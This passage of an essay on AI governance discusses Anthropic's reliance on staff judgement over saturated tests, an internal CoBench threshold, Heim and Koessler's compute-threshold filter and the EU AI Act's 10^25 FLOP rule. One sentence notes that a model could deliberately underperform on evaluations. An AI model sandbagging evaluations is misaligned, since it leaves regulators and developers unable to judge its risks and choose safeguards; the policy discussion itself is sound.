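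Judgement handles bad data and new technology better. A person can notice that one score caused a jump, or that the tests no longer distinguish between models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic no longer ran many of its automated research tests, which had become too easy for recent models, and relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model. That experience may well be more informative than a test that every new model passes, but outsiders cannot check it. For several thresholds, Zvi asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind.

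Anthropic has partly answered that question for one threshold. CoBench, an internal test, measures how well a model can find the causes of technical problems that the company's engineers have solved. Anthropic expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85 percent, and perhaps much more. A score below 85 percent is therefore evidence that a model could not replace them, but a higher score would not prove that it could. This rule leaves room for judgement but limits how far the company can explain away a result.

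Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter, because developers can measure it cheaply and outsiders can in principle verify it. Models above the threshold would then undergo evaluations and risk assessments, whose results would determine which safeguards are necessary. They compare this with American environmental regulation, in which a contaminant above a set concentration leads to a fuller assessment. They don't want evaluations to replace the filter, partly because companies could choose which ones to run or a model could deliberately underperform.

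Their filter can include a safety margin. Better techniques after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so they suggest that regulators could set the threshold about an order of magnitude lower. The lower threshold covers more harmless models, and at recent growth rates it covers frontier models 17 to 20 months earlier. This margin is acceptable if the first duties are light. Heavier precautions can also start at the filter if a developer can drop them once an assessment shows they are unnecessary.

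Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, objects that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that the proxy is crude, so they would not use it alone to decide on most safeguards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats compute as a filter and recommends a mechanism for updating it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the approach "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Imprecision matters less when the threshold is only an initial filter, where a mistake means some paperwork and an evaluation for the developer, than it would if the threshold alone decided whether a company could release a model.

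The EU AI Act already works somewhat like this. The duty applies to the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP unless the provider can show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Under Anthropic's policy, the duty starts only when the company itself concludes that the threshold has been met. Inconclusive evidence therefore leaves the duty in place under the Act but doesn't trigger it under Anthropic's policy.
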